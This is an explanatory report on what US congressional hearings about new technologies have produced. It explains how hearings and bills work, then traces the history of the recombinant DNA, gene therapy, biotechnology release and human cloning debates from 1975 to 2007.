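# What Congressional Hearings on Emerging Technologies Have Produced, from Recombinant DNA to Frontier AI

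## What a congressional hearing is and what can follow from one

A congressional hearing is a session at which a committee of the US House of Representatives or Senate takes statements from witnesses and questions them. A hearing does not itself change the law. Since the 1970s, committees have held hearings on new technologies including recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms), encryption, social media and artificial intelligence, and what followed has varied widely. On April 10 and 11, 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered questions from senators and then from House members about the company's handling of personal data. No federal privacy law followed. On April 11, President Trump signed a statute that exposed websites to prosecution and lawsuits for facilitating sex trafficking.

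### Kinds of hearing

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a primer by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, sorts hearings into four types. A legislative hearing gathers information about the subject of an existing or potential bill. The committee is expected to hold a markup later, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to advance it. An oversight hearing reviews how agencies carry out the law. An investigative hearing deals with alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties and tends to be the most adversarial. A confirmation hearing, which only the Senate holds, examines a presidential nominee.

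The types of hearing overlap, and The Lugar Center's *Category Descriptions*, written for an index of committee oversight, uses narrower categories. One is oversight of the private sector, with the hearings on Enron's finances, the tobacco industry and steroids in professional sports as examples. Another is fact finding, where a committee hears from experts or interested groups and usually no executive branch official. Zuckerberg's two days of testimony count as private-sector oversight, while a hearing where a panel of AI scientists testifies with no bill under consideration counts as fact finding.

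A hearing's label affects what to expect afterward, since a legislative hearing is at least held with a possible bill in mind. But the Congressional Research Service notes that even then, no rule requires a committee to base a bill on the testimony or to hold a markup. A committee can also act on a bill without holding a hearing, apart from a few cases such as the annual budget resolution.

### Who testifies, and on what terms

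Witnesses testify only by invitation. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them, and then the chair sends a letter setting out the subject, the date and any limit on speaking time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Staff also consider the order of witnesses and may include a celebrity to attract media coverage.

The chair comes from the majority party, so the majority has the larger say in choosing witnesses. In most hearings it also invites the minority's choices, after some bargaining between the two parties' staffs. Under House rules, if most of the minority members ask before the hearing ends, they get at least one day for their own witnesses, a right that the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) traces to a 1970 reform act. They seldom ask, but in April 2017 the House Financial Services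 Committee heard testimony on a banking bill on the 26th and had to sit again on the 28th at the minority's request. Even on the minority's day, the chair sets the time and place and decides whether to swear in the witnesses, and the committee still judges what testimony is relevant. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations.

*Hearings on the Hill*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, treats testimony as the product of "the committee's selective search for information". This makes it harder to credit a witness whose view prevailed, since the committee may have invited the witness because that view was already gaining ground.

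Witnesses submit a written statement before the hearing and give only a short summary aloud, so their detailed proposals are more likely to be in the text than in the video. Senate rules call for the statement at least a day ahead, and individual committees usually want it 24 to 72 hours ahead. House witnesses from outside government must also file a disclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), the disclosure includes a curriculum vitae, any federal grants or foreign-government money from the past 36 months that relates to the hearing's subject, and any post as director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in that subject. It does not cover ordinary private funding, so a professor whose laboratory runs on a technology company's gift need not mention the gift under that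 rule unless the professor also holds such a post.

Any senator may administer an oath, but most committees rarely do so at legislative hearings, according to a guide on testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. Oaths are more common at investigative and confirmation hearings, and subpoenas are more common at investigative ones. Most people gladly accept an invitation to testify because it gives them a public platform, but a standing committee can subpoena a witness who declines. Some committees leave that decision to the chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority), and others require a vote.

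Questioning usually alternates between the parties, often in five-minute turns, and staff draft many of the questions. Senators often send further questions in writing after the session. The written answers can be more precise than spoken testimony because witnesses have time to compose them. Committees may print these answers in the published record along with the statements, so the record is a good place to check what a witness asked for.

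### From hearing to signature

After a hearing, a committee that wants to advance a bill schedules a markup. In the House, the chair must give about three days' notice and put the bill's text online at least 24 hours beforehand. Members offer amendments and then vote on whether to report the bill, meaning send it to the full chamber, usually with a written report that explains its purpose. House committees filed 332 such reports in the first eight months of 2026, and Senate committees filed 35, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026).

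In the House, a simple majority can pass a bill once the leadership brings it to the floor. In the Senate, members can prolong debate on most bills, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a bill with 55 supporters can fail without coming to a final vote. Certain budget bills are exempt from that threshold. Both chambers must then pass the same text, sometimes after a conference committee of members from each chamber settles the differences. The president signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, President Biden vetoed 13 measures and Congress overrode none.

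Most bills never reach the president for signature or veto. The table adds up the two yearly tallies for that Congress from the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026).

| Stage reached, 2023–24 | House bills | Senate bills |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 10,556 | 5,646 |
| Report by a committee of the same chamber | 831 | 547 |
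| Passage in the same chamber | 660 | 275 |
| Passage in the other chamber | 178 | 95 |

More than nine bills in ten stop in committee. Others stop between the chambers. The House passed 660 of its own bills, and the Senate passed 178 of them. Including joint resolutions, which have the force of law once signed, members introduced 16,554 measures, and 274 of them, or 1.7 percent, became law. Some of these laws did very little, such as one that named a veterans' clinic in Indian River, Michigan, and another that ordered commemorative coins for the Marine Corps.

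The current Congress, the 119th, has been only slightly faster. DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 laws by mid-October 2026, the second fewest of any Congress in four decades. USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026) reports 149 laws out of 17,500 bills by December 2, compared with 137 laws at the same point in the 118th, and an average of 455 laws per two-year term since 1981.

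These percentages understate what Congress enacts, because the text of a dead bill can reappear inside a larger one. The larger bill is usually a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense or spending bill, which Congress can hardly let fail. Many bills also become law at the end of a term. President Biden signed the defense bill for 2025 on December 23, 2024, as the 159th law of that Congress, and the remaining 115 laws followed within about two weeks. A provision that became law that month may have been proposed a year or more earlier.

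Bills can skip the early stages. On March 1, 2023, the Senate passed a bill to declassify intelligence on the origin of COVID-19, the same day Senator Josh Hawley introduced it. The House passed it nine days later, and the president signed it on March 20. No committee in either chamber reported it.

### Why several committees claim one technology

Each committee has a jurisdiction, the range of subjects on which it may handle bills. Congress based these jurisdictions on long-standing areas of government, so a new technology falls under several of them. In the Senate, the Commerce Committee covers AI issues involving consumer protection and technical standards, Judiciary covers copyright and liability, Armed Services covers weapons, and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs covers the government's own use of software. The House has its own committees with jurisdiction over AI. Zuckerberg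 testified at a joint hearing of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees, then before the House Energy and Commerce Committee the next day.

The Senate's rule is to send each bill to the committee whose subject predominates in it, though the U.S. Senate's *Frequently Asked Questions about Committees* notes that several committees may also consider a bill, in turn or at once. The House spreads bills more widely, and it referred the 2023 bill that raised the federal debt ceiling to 14 committees. That bill still became law within five days of its introduction because the government was about to run out of borrowing authority. An ordinary bill on a new technology has no such deadline, and it can stall in each extra committee.

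Hearings face no comparable obstacle, because a chair can call one on any aspect of a technology within the committee's jurisdiction, without a bill or the consent of other committees. A hearing is an easy way for a committee to gather information and stake a claim to the subject. Several committees can therefore hold a long series of hearings on the same technology while no single committee can write the law.

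### Five possible results

Hearings can have five kinds of outcomes, and a single hearing can have more than one. The examples come from the three private-sector investigations in the Lugar Center's list.

- A statute, meaning a law that both chambers pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. After the collapse of the energy company Enron and a round of hearings in early 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting that July.
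- A new or strengthened agency or commission. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a board to inspect auditors. A commission is weaker: it is a temporary body that gives Congress independent advice, and Congress may ignore the advice.
- Executive action, in which the president or an agency uses powers already on the books. In 1996, two years after tobacco executives told a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, the Food and Drug Administration issued rules on cigarettes. The Supreme Court threw them out in 2000 because Congress had never given the agency that power.
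- Self-regulation, where an industry or a profession adopts rules for itself, often to head off legislation. In March 2005 a House committee subpoenaed baseball players to testify about steroids, and members introduced bills with stiff penalties. By November the league and the players' union had agreed on much longer suspensions.
- Nothing. This covers hearings that failed to move anyone, and also hearings at which some of the witnesses had asked Congress to leave matters alone and got their wish.

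### When testimony deserves credit

Classifying a hearing's results is easier than showing that a witness contributed to them. Crediting a witness depends on the timing and content of the result and on whether something else explains it better.

Testimony can influence a law only if it comes before the decision, which is usually made well before the president signs the bill. The House passed the sex-trafficking bill in February 2018 and the Senate passed it in March, so Zuckerberg's testimony to both chambers in April could not have affected it. The White House and the Speaker of the House settled the terms of the 2023 debt-ceiling bill before the bill was introduced.

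For the content to match, the outcome has to include something the witness asked for, and a specific request, such as a named agency or a numerical threshold, is stronger evidence than a general wish that Congress should act. Sometimes a member of Congress makes the connection explicitly. In September 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had published a framework for AI legislation, told a hearing that he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others", as Ban and colleagues report. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had testified that May. This is better evidence than exists for most witnesses, but a chair thanking a panel has reason to be generous, and a framework is only a proposal. An outcome can also resemble testimony because the witness endorsed an idea that the committee's staff had already drafted.

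The hardest requirement to meet is that no other pressure explains the outcome as well as the testimony does. In the case of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Senate Banking Committee held ten hearings in early 2002, heard witnesses recommend an independent overseer for auditors, and on June 18 approved a bill that would create one. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a fraud of nearly four billion dollars. The Senate passed the bill in July by 97 votes to 0. The testimony meets the requirements of timing and content and may well account for some of the bill's wording, but WorldCom is a much better explanation for the speed and margin of its passage.

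The fact that a law passed after a hearing does not show that the hearing caused it. Committees hold legislative hearings on subjects they already expect to take to a markup, so hearings would come before laws even if no witness ever changed a vote. Whatever led the chair to take up the bill, such as a scandal, a request from the president or an expiring program, probably influenced the other members as well. Ban and colleagues add that once there is a specific bill, members seek out particular witnesses to help the majority pass it, which makes the hearing part of the campaign for the bill. Looking only at hearings that preceded laws also leaves out all the hearings that no law followed. Crediting a witness requires finding something in the result that the other pressures probably would not have produced.

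## Recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1978

Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA. Between 1975 and 1977, several committees held hearings on it, members introduced more than a dozen bills, and the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, asked for a statute. Laboratories followed rules issued by the NIH, which stayed in place after the bills failed.

### The technique and the Asilomar conference

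By the early 1970s biologists could use enzymes to cut DNA at specific points, leaving ends that would stick to other pieces of cut DNA. A researcher could splice an animal gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divided, it made another copy of the gene. Researchers hoped to study genes this way and to make drugs such as insulin.

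Scientists splicing genes most often used the bacterium *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut. They worried that the altered bacteria might produce a toxin, resist antibiotics or carry DNA from a cancer virus, and then spread beyond the laboratory. Yi (2025) traces the alarm to experiments planned by Janet Mertz and John Morrow, graduate students of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into bacteria. Another biologist telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object, and the laboratory dropped the plan.

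In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen spliced genes in bacteria, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. Berg chaired the resulting committee. In July 1974 it asked researchers to put off certain experiments, called on NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan found no known case of a scientist breaking this voluntary pause.

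About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California. They voted to resume work under safeguards that increased with the estimated risk, and not to do the most worrying experiments. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that only four or five people voted against the final statement. He also writes that a panel of lawyers spoke the night before about liability and workplace regulators, which made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Science for the People, an activist group, had sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss it.

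### The NIH guidelines

The day after Asilomar ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met and adopted the conference statement as interim rules. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director later that year, issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped organize Asilomar, gave lawmakers in Sacramento a plain account of the guidelines in *Testimony/California State Legislature* (Singer, 1977).

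The guidelines banned some experiments, including any that used DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, transferred genes for potent toxins or released an altered organism into the environment. They required two kinds of containment for the rest. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility built for maximum containment. Biological containment meant using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Its EK2 level required that no more than one in 100 million of the plasmids or viruses carrying the foreign DNA survive outside special laboratory conditions. Experiments with a mixture of unidentified gene fragments needed stronger containment than those with a single purified gene, because the mixture might contain something harmful.

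NIH enforced these rules by threatening to withdraw grants. By March 1977, according to Singer, they covered all federally funded work. They did not bind drug companies using their own money. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association had adopted the rules as its safety standard, but nobody could inspect a member firm or punish it for ignoring them. Most of the argument in Congress concerned this gap.

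### The hearings

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts held the first hearing on April 22, 1975, two months after Asilomar. The catalogue entry for the Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee's *Genetic engineering 1975* (1975) gives its subject as the relationship of a free society and its scientific community. Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. Others objected to the choice of an active gene-splicer to lead the group drafting the rules. Time's *Doomsday* quotes Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, who said it was like "having the chairman of General Motors write the specifications for safety belts".

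Kennedy responded with a bill to create a national commission to study new biomedical science. According to Spivak's law review article on Congress's reactions to biomedical advances, the Senate passed the bill in May 1976, but it died in the House. After NIH issued the guidelines, Kennedy wrote to Fredrickson to welcome them and urge their use throughout the research community, including industry. In September 1976, his subcommittee held a hearing on whether to apply them that widely.

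By the following spring the administration had its own proposal. Fredrickson chaired a committee of federal agencies whose lawyers had examined four existing laws, on workplace safety, toxic substances, hazardous cargo and communicable disease. They concluded that no law or combination of laws clearly covered all the research, and that a company could challenge any attempt to apply one more broadly. On March 17, 1977 Fredrickson took this finding to the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, chaired by Paul Rogers of Florida. In the hearing transcript, *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977), he asks for a law that would license facilities, register projects and set one national standard overriding state and local laws. It would cover production as well as research, so that no firm could avoid regulation by calling its laboratory a pilot plant. The day before, Joseph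 Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW, which included NIH), had called such a law unusual for basic science but justified.

Fredrickson made much the same request on April 6 to Kennedy's subcommittee, which was considering S. 1217, the administration's bill. Kennedy had introduced it with reservations. In *Summary Statement*, Fredrickson (1977) also warned that public control of science should not go "beyond what is clearly required for public safety". He wanted Congress to extend the guidelines and do little else.

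A third subcommittee, under Ray Thornton of Arkansas, had no bill to consider and spent twelve days between March and September 1977 on wider questions of science policy. Its witnesses included the president of Cetus, an early biotechnology company, a research executive from the drug maker Eli Lilly, and prominent critics such as the Harvard biologist George Wald. Singer testified first. *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), the House Committee on Science and Technology's record of the hearings, includes a talk in which she describes "an urgent need" to extend the guidelines, in enforceable form, to work without federal funding. She thought NIH was the wrong agency to do this because it was also the main sponsor of the research.

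The critics who testified or sent papers to Thornton wanted different things. Some doubted that the work was worth the risk. One paper argued that collecting more pig insulin from slaughterhouses, which suited most diabetics, would be safer than having *E. coli* make insulin in people's intestines. Marc Lappé, an ethicist at California's health department, accepted that basic science flourishes without regulation, but he wanted to keep some public control available and urged Congress to insist on public involvement and education.

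The last major hearing of 1977 concerned a breach of the guidelines at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Cook-Deegan reconstructs what happened:

- In mid-January the NIH advisory committee approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the guidelines also required the NIH director to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher six months in the country, heard of the approval by telephone, through another laboratory, and went ahead.
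- Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on February 4 that the plasmid was still uncertified. By March 2 he knew that he had cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.
- On March 19, after his department chair had spoken to NIH's deputy director, he destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was less safe than pBR322.
- The university announced the result on May 23 and did not mention the breach. NIH certified pBR322 on July 7.
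- The journal *Science* broke the story on September 30.

In November Senator Adlai Stevenson III of Illinois questioned the UCSF scientists about each of these events and Fredrickson about how NIH had handled them. He told the scientists that if laws followed, their own conduct would be the cause. Neither NIH nor the university took further action. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case questioned the findings of both institutions' inquiries and some statements made at the hearing. The university was appealing that decision when Cook-Deegan wrote. Stevenson did obtain a public account of the breach that NIH had not volunteered, though it may have been incomplete.

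### The bills compared

Counts of the bills vary with the period covered and how repeats are treated. Spivak counts 14 distinct bills through the end of 1978, all from Democrats, and the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives at least 12. Nearly all the serious bills would have made the NIH guidelines the national safety standard, so the disputes were about who would enforce it and how.

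The table compares the administration's proposal, as Fredrickson described it, with the version of S. 1217 that Kennedy's committee reported in July 1977 and the interim bill that House staff drafted the following winter.

| | Administration, spring 1977 | Kennedy's committee, July 1977 | House interim bill, early 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | HEW | New 11-member national commission, six of them not biologists | HEW, with a separate commission that would only study the issue |
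| Licensing and inspection | Licenses for facilities, registration of projects | Licenses for facilities, with 50 federal inspectors | No licenses; HEW could inspect or leave most inspection to local committees |
| State and local rules | Federal standard overrides them | Stricter local rules allowed | Overridden unless stricter and necessary to protect health or the environment |

Kennedy's committee argued that HEW should not regulate research that its own agency funded. Singer's objection to NIH was similar, though she had not asked for a commission. The committee's report put the first-year cost at $3.6 million. Biologists objected to the cost, to the fines, and above all to the commission's majority of non-biologists. Rogers's subcommittee approved a milder bill, H.R. 7897, which left authority with HEW and met most of the scientific societies' demands.

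The interim bill came from talks in December 1977 between congressional staff, the White House and NIH. After the Stevenson hearing, Fredrickson had come to think that NIH would have to give up on self-regulation unless a mild law passed within months. Burke Zimmerman, who worked for Rogers's subcommittee, explains the bill in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. The bill would have lasted two years and applied the guidelines' technical sections to everyone, public or private. HEW could have suspended grants to violators, fined them $5,000 or gone to court for an injunction. The fine was mainly for companies, which had no grants to lose.

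Zimmerman is especially careful about preemption, the displacement of state and local laws by a federal one. Earlier drafts had left some safe experiments out of the definition of recombinant DNA, which would also have left them without federal protection, so a city could have banned them. The interim bill therefore defined the technique broadly and left exemptions to the guidelines, so that preemption would still cover exempt experiments. Fredrickson personally endorsed the bill as "the most promising solution yet proposed".

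Zimmerman also mentions a way to apply the guidelines to everyone without going through Congress. In 1976 the Environmental Defense Fund had proposed using section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets HEW issue rules against the spread of disease. The administration reviewed the idea again that winter and found it legally workable, but officials thought it would set a bad precedent because the same reading of the law might justify regulating many other activities.

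### Why no bill passed

One reason is that biologists became less afraid. The only *E. coli* strain that the guidelines allowed, K-12, had lived in laboratories for decades and rarely settled in the human gut. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had responded to the 1974 appeal by asking for tighter restrictions in a 16-page memorandum. In April 1977 he sent Fredrickson evidence that supported loosening them. Specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that year concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen.

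Stanley Cohen also reported that living *E. coli* cells could themselves join fragments of mouse DNA to a plasmid. If bacteria already did this in nature, recombinant DNA made in a laboratory was less novel than people had feared. However, Cohen had treated the cells to make them take up the DNA, so his experiment showed that such an exchange was possible but not how often it happened outside a laboratory.

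Scientists took this evidence to Congress. In June 1977, 137 people at the annual conference that had raised the alarm four years earlier signed a letter against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's approving account, *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. More than two dozen scientific groups agreed on principles for any legislation, including HEW control and a strong role for researchers on local safety committees. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted at the time the irony that some of those lobbying hardest had been the first to call for caution. Berg was disillusioned, and wrote to a senator in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to the magazine Distillations.

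Preemption divided people who otherwise agreed on the safety rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted some research at its universities and lifted the ban only in early 1977, after a citizens' board reviewed the risks. Universities wanted a federal law that would prevent similar local bans, while environmental groups wanted local governments to keep the right to set stricter rules. *Playing to Win*, a Harvard Crimson article of March 1978, describes Harvard's lobbying and quotes a congressional aide who called the House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". It also reports a rumor that Kennedy's next bill would have no preemption clause.

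The bills also met difficulties within Congress. Zimmerman writes that they lost momentum because a flood of amendments about administrative detail slowed the markups. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) points to animosity between the chairmen of the House committee and the subcommittee shaping the bill. In the Senate, Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin offered an amendment built partly on the House text, and in September 1977 Kennedy put off action on his own bill. The House interim bill did not become law either, although the NIH director backed it, universities had lobbied for its central clause, and the two House chairmen, Harley Staggers and Rogers, had agreed to cosponsor it.

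### What remained

The guidelines and the advisory committee remained in place after the bills failed. In 1978 Califano had the committee expanded to include more people from outside science, and Fredrickson agreed despite some misgivings. Its new chairman was Ray Thornton, who had run the House science-policy hearings before leaving Congress. Fredrickson later decided that Thornton and the lay members had helped calm the politics of the subject.

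Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They eased the containment required for most *E. coli* work and gave universities and other research institutions more responsibility for enforcement. By about 1982, little federal oversight of ordinary laboratory experiments remained. The committee later reviewed human gene therapy.

Companies followed the rules without a statute requiring them to. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, federal agencies used their regulatory powers to compel private laboratories to comply, but this is hard to reconcile with the 1977 finding that no existing law clearly covered them. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, gives a more convincing account in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He writes that Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted plans for large-scale production around 1980, and that the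 committee reviewed them until the Food and Drug Administration was ready to take over. University researchers had less choice. A Harvard scientist lost access to his recombinant DNA grants for five months after someone alleged that he lacked the right paperwork, before investigators cleared him of breaking the guidelines.

### Restraint or successful lobbying

Admirers of Asilomar credit the scientists with accepting limits on their own work before anyone had been hurt. Walters defends the episode on these grounds and estimates that the caution delayed the field by two or three years at most. Skeptics say the profession wrote its own rules to keep others from writing them, and then lobbied against the bills. There is evidence for both readings, and some of it supports both. The scientists at Asilomar did restrict themselves, but they united partly because lawyers had just told them who else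 might restrict their work.

The hearings did not prompt the guidelines. Berg's committee asked for them in July 1974, and NIH set up its advisory committee that October, six months before Kennedy's first hearing. Fredrickson and Singer then asked Congress mainly to extend the guidelines to private industry and make them enforceable there, but Congress never did.

There is a stronger case that testimony led to the 1978 change in the committee's membership, which followed the hearings and gave critics such as Lappé some of the public involvement they had wanted. But Califano had the power to order the change and was inclined to do so, Cambridge had already shown that a citizens' board could handle the subject, and Friends of the Earth was suing NIH over the environmental effects of the research. The hearings probably added to this pressure, though no particular witness stands out.

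The evidence that lobbying worked is strongest for Kennedy's commission. The scientists' letter came in June 1977, the societies attacked the bill over the summer, and Kennedy backed away in September. Lobbying is a weaker explanation for why Congress passed no law at all, because the interim bill also failed, even though it offered universities much of what they had lobbied for. By then fear had eased, which reduced the pressure to pass a bill, and the dispute over local rules was still unresolved.

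Historians and participants returned to the question at Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos, who led the planning of the anniversary meeting, said people remember the conference as a model of ethical self-government, a needless injury to science, or an elite's attempt to escape oversight. Hurlbut (2025) writes in *Taking responsibility* that the 1975 conference's legacy lies more in the approach to self-regulation it established than in its particular rules. But Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that the biosafety rules it led to are still in force in the United States. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers on the 1975 panel, told Michigan Public (2025) that although concern about danger had prompted the meeting, most of the scientists there were excited about doing the work.

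## Gene therapy, cloning, genetic discrimination and embryo editing since 1982

The NIH committee remained after the recombinant DNA bills failed, but it had written its rules for laboratories. By the early 1980s some researchers wanted to put new genes into patients, and others wanted to spray altered bacteria on crops. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene transfer on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. NIH later cut some of his funding.

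### Gore's hearings and the review of gene therapy

On November 16, 1982, Albert Gore, then a congressman from Tennessee, held a hearing on human genetic engineering as chair of the House science committee's investigations subcommittee (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Human Genetic Engineering*, 1982). The hearing focused on *Splicing Life* (1982), a report published that month by the President's Commission, a federal panel on medical ethics. The witnesses included Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, who had directed the commission's staff.

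The commission regarded adding a gene to a patient's body cells as a new kind of medical treatment that existing rules on human experiments could largely handle. It was much warier of changes that the patient's children would inherit. It wanted a public body to oversee the work, and suggested either broadening the NIH committee's role and membership or creating a new commission outside NIH.

NIH expanded the committee's role, which required no new law. By 1985 a working group under LeRoy Walters had drawn up questions for every applicant about the disease, the alternatives, the risks and the patient's consent. The committee debated the answers in public. In September 1990 NIH doctors treated a four-year-old girl with an inherited immune deficiency by returning her own white blood cells to her with a working copy of the gene she lacked. The review process was in place less than three years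 after the hearing, and the first approved treatment came nearly eight years after the hearing.

A longtime member of the House science committee later credited Gore's hearings with contributing to this process. The hearings' timing and content fit that account, but the commission would have sent NIH the same advice without them, and the Cline affair had already embarrassed the agency. Gore probably added publicity and some fear that Congress would act if NIH did not.

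The committee lost its power to approve trials in 1997, and the decision passed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a University of Pennsylvania trial. His father later testified to a Senate subcommittee, and a month after his testimony NIH and the FDA announced closer monitoring of trials. NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials in 2019.

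In 1983, Gore proposed a presidential commission on human genetic engineering. Congress instead created its own Biomedical Ethics Board, in a health research law that it enacted over President Reagan's veto in November 1985. Six senators and six representatives, evenly split by party, were to supervise a panel of outside experts, whose assignments included a report on human genetic engineering. The experts first met in 1988 and met only twice. The board deadlocked over appointments, largely because its members disagreed about abortion, and closed in September 1989 without issuing a report.

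### Engineered organisms outdoors and the Coordinated Framework

In June 1983 Gore's subcommittee considered the release of engineered organisms. Ecologists, including Martin Alexander of Cornell, testified that any one release was unlikely to do damage but that the damage could be serious. They wanted people who understood ecology to review each release beforehand, but the NIH committee had few such members. In early 1984 the subcommittee's staff issued a report that favored a review panel drawn from several agencies.

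The question became urgent when the activist Jeremy Rifkin's foundation sued over an NIH-approved University of California field test of a bacterium altered to reduce frost damage on crops. Judge John Sirica stopped the test in May 1984. A company planning a nearly identical test did not need NIH's approval, and a court later refused to block the company's test.

The White House proposed a policy at the end of 1984 and issued the final version as the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). It divided regulation among agencies by a product's intended use. The FDA took drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture took crops and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency took microbes used as pesticides and most other microbes that companies meant to release into the environment. The agencies would rely mainly on laws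 that Congress had passed before genetic engineering existed.

*Modified Rules for Modified Bugs* (Marchant 1988) describes the framework's goal as clearing up confusion about the federal role, with deliberate release as the main concern. The ecologists therefore got agency review of outdoor tests three years after they testified, but not a strong joint panel. The 1984 proposal included a board with power to supervise and review, but the committee that replaced it could only coordinate the agencies (Hoffmann 1989). The framework also came with few new regulations.

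The lawsuit explains the timing better than the hearing does, and industry had its own reasons to want predictable rules. The announcement in the Reagan Library (1986) covers both safety and the expectation that biotechnology would become a major industry. The hearing did put the weakness of NIH review on the record 11 months before a judge relied on a similar objection.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult ewe's cell. They had moved the cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, grown an embryo and placed it in another ewe. President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked his bioethics commission for advice within 90 days.

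Committees in both chambers held hearings within three weeks of the news. The Senate's was titled *Scientific Discoveries in Cloning* (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Ian Wilmut, who led the Dolly work, told senators that he opposed cloning people but asked them not to write a ban so broad that it stopped other research. In June the bioethics commission recommended a federal law against creating a child by cloning. Clinton sent Congress such a bill, but no member introduced it that year.

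Interest revived in January 1998, when Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, said he meant to clone people and already had volunteers. Senators Bond, Frist and Lott responded with S. 1601, which would have made it a crime to create a human embryo by the Dolly method for any purpose. Senate leaders brought it to the floor a week later without sending it through a committee. On February 11 a motion to end debate failed 42 to 54, short of the 60 votes it needed. All 42 supporters were Republicans opposed to abortion, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that favors limits on human genetic technology.

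Almost nobody in that debate defended cloning babies. In a letter included in the Congressional Record (1998), the American Cancer Society agreed that human cloning should not go ahead but warned that the bill could restrict "critical scientific research". An opponent of the bill also cited letters from 27 Nobel laureates, industry groups and nearly every patient organization.

The trouble was that cloning for reproduction and cloning for research begin the same way, by putting a cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. To produce a baby, a doctor places the resulting embryo in a womb, while a researcher takes it apart for stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue and might one day supply grafts matched to a patient.

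People who considered an embryo a human life thought research cloning was at least as bad as reproductive cloning, because it always destroyed the embryo. They saw a ban on implantation alone as a law requiring every cloned embryo to die. They also doubted that anyone could police what clinics did with cloned embryos once it was legal to make them. Patient groups and biologists would not accept prison terms for laboratory work. Each side preferred no law to the other side's law, and Senate rules let either side block a vote.

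In late 2000 and early 2001, two teams announced plans to clone people, and in March 2001 members of both testified before a House subcommittee. Their testimony probably did more to build support for a ban than any ethicist's did. That July, the House voted 265 to 162 to outlaw cloning for both reproduction and research (Congressional Research Service, 2002). A National Academies panel then recommended a legal ban only on cloning for reproduction.

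In December 2002 Clonaid, a company tied to a religious movement that favors cloning, said it had produced the first cloned baby, but few scientists believed it. The House passed its cloning ban again two months later, by 241 to 155. Under the bill, attempting to clone an embryo would have carried up to ten years in prison, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The center counted about 44 cloning bills since 1997. The Senate passed neither House bill. In June 2007 the House voted down a bill that would have banned only reproductive cloning, 204 to 213.

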